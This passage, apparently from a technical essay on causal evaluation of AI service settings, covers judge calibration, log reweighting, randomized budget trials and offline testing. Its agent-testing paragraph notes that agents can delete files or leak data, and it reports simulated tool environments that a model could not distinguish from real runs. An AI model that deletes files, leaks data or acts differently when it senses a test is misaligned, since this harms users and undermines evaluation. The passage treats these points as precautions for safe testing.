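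The ranking of methods changes when the goal is to estimate each system's average score, which is closer to what a dose-response curve requires. With 20,000 logged ratings and between 100 and 800 experimental ones, the learned-features method had the smallest typical error, 0.020. Pooling and the log alone both had errors of 0.048, and the experiment alone had an error of 0.084. A doubly robust correction reduced the log-only error to 0.039 but nearly doubled the experiment-only error, because the correction relied on so few ratings.

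A second test used stored fixes for software bugs. Learned features did best when the score rewarded tidy fixes, and log-based methods did better when it mostly rewarded fixes that worked. No method was always best, and the confounding in both tests was artificial. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized trial.

### What changes for a continuous setting

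The theorem covers only models included in the experiment, and no experiment can include every possible budget. But r(L, M) depends on the answer, not on the budget that produced it, so the same proof works for a budget outside the experiment if the experiment already includes scored answers like the ones that budget produces.

Suppose an experiment assigns each hard request a budget of 4 or 8, and 80% of users are satisfied with a correct answer and 30% with a wrong one. Suppose also that satisfaction depends only on whether the answer is correct. No request in the experiment had a budget of 6, but replay at that budget gives correct answers 60% of the time. We would therefore expect 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 60% of users to be satisfied at that budget.

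At a budget of 2, only 8% of answers are correct, and the same calculation gives 34% satisfaction. But if five in six requests run out of tokens at that budget and return nothing, the 30% satisfaction rate for wrong answers may not apply to them, because the experiment contained no blank answers. If only 5% of users are satisfied with a blank answer, overall satisfaction is 13%. Replay shows which answers are blank, but a person still has to rate some of them under random assignment.

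A larger thinking budget also makes users wait longer, which can violate the condition that the setting affects outcomes only through the answer. The analyst can treat the delay as part of M, but then the experiment must cover similar delays, and replay must reproduce the delays of the live service.

### Scoring replayed answers with a cheap judge

When experts must grade the answers, replay produces more text than they can read. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, score all the answers with a cheap AI judge and a small share with a trusted grader as well. They fit an increasing curve that converts the judge's scores into expected trusted scores. A better version also corrects for the judge's tendency to overrate long answers. To correct any remaining bias, they add to the estimate the average difference between trusted and predicted scores (trusted minus predicted)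 on the answers the trusted grader scored. They compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap that refits the curve on each resample.

The test used 4,961 prompts and five configurations of Llama models, including one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 was the trusted grader, so the results measure how well a cheap judge can match a better one, not how well it can match people. Scoring fresh answers ordered 94% of configuration pairs correctly, averaged over different amounts of data. With about 5,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, it ordered 99% correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. Raw judge scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly, but their nominal 95% intervals never contained the true value.

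Reweighting old answers did much worse. This method gives a logged answer more weight if the new configuration is more likely to produce it. It ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. For the configurations that differed from the logged one, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% of the log, but the share of pairs ordered correctly rose only to 47%.

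Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage. Only 19% to 49% of logged answers were typical of the new configurations, and smoothing the weights could not add the missing answers. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights differ from their average by only about 22%, so the estimate stays close to the plain average of the logged answers. The probabilities were also unreliable. Even for a copy of the logged configuration, the unsmoothed weights gave an effective sample size of 26% instead of nearly 100%.

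This result is about the probabilities of whole answers. A router's log can be easier to reweight, because the weights depend only on how the router chose the budget, and the operator can record that exactly.

A judge calibrated at one setting may be wrong at another. For the unhelpful configuration, the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each configuration with 50 to 200 trusted labels. For a thinking budget, that means labeling answers from the default and both ends of the range, particularly if larger budgets produce longer answers.

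### Designing the missing data collection

The simplest improvement is to log the probability (or, for a continuous budget, the density) with which the router chose each setting, along with the router's version and inputs. Logging these when the choice is made adds almost no overhead.

The operator can also add a little randomness to every setting. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes such an experiment in online advertising. The system applied random multipliers to the thresholds that control which ads appear prominently, and analysts reweighted the results to predict the effect of other thresholds. The predictions closely matched measurements from a separate share of traffic that ran with thresholds about 18% lower.

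Such predictions can cover larger changes when the setting is randomized more widely. Suppose a router multiplies each budget by a random factor with a standard deviation of about 20% (0.2 on the logarithmic scale). Reweighting 10,000 requests to represent an 18% budget cut then leaves an effective sample size of about 3,700. With a standard deviation of 10%, it would be about 195. Neither amount of randomness would be enough to predict what happens when a hard request's budget falls from 6 to 2, because that change is more than five standard deviations even in the 20% case.

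Distant settings need deliberate trials where the non-overlap ratio is high. In the invented log, the operator needs to try a budget of 2 only on hard requests and a budget of 8 only on easy ones. The operator should start with 2 because the bounds from monotonicity are wider there, even though the non-overlap ratio is higher at 8.

Suppose the operator randomly selects 400 hard requests and gives them a budget of 2. The standard error of their success rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 0.014. Hard requests are 40% of traffic, so they contribute about 0.005 to the standard error of the overall curve. Uncertainty about easy requests, estimated from a log of 10,000 requests, raises the total to about 0.006. That is easily precise enough to detect the extrapolation error of 0.144.

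The trial would also cause about 200 failures that the usual budgets would have avoided. A pilot with 40 requests would cause only about 20 such failures and would still be informative, because about three requests would succeed, compared with the 18 predicted by the fitted line. The operator should decide in advance what result would stop the trial.

The unit of random assignment has to match the outcome. If one answer affects the next question, the operator should randomize whole conversations. To measure effects that develop over weeks, like those in the study by Kirk and colleagues, the operator has to keep each user on one setting throughout.

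### Settings too risky to try on users

Some settings, such as very weak safety training or strong steering toward risk-taking, could cause serious harm. Operators should not randomly assign even a few users to them. They can instead test these settings offline by replaying stored requests and adversarial prompts without showing anyone the answers. Testing a different level of safety training requires a new training run rather than replay.

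Agents need further precautions because they can delete files or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate tool responses in coding tasks, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of this material.

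Simulated users are a weaker substitute for real ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used language models to predict the results of experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating them to human data closed the gap, but calibration works only if the simulated response captures the treatment's whole effect on people and its relation to human responses stays the same. Persson and colleagues conclude that researchers generally can't verify these conditions for a new intervention without human outcomes, which are missing for an untried setting.

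For moderate psychological risks, volunteers may be an option. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout.

Rare harms are hard to measure even offline. If a million replayed conversations contain no catastrophic failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million at 95% confidence. A service with 100 million similar conversations a day could then have about 300 such failures a day.
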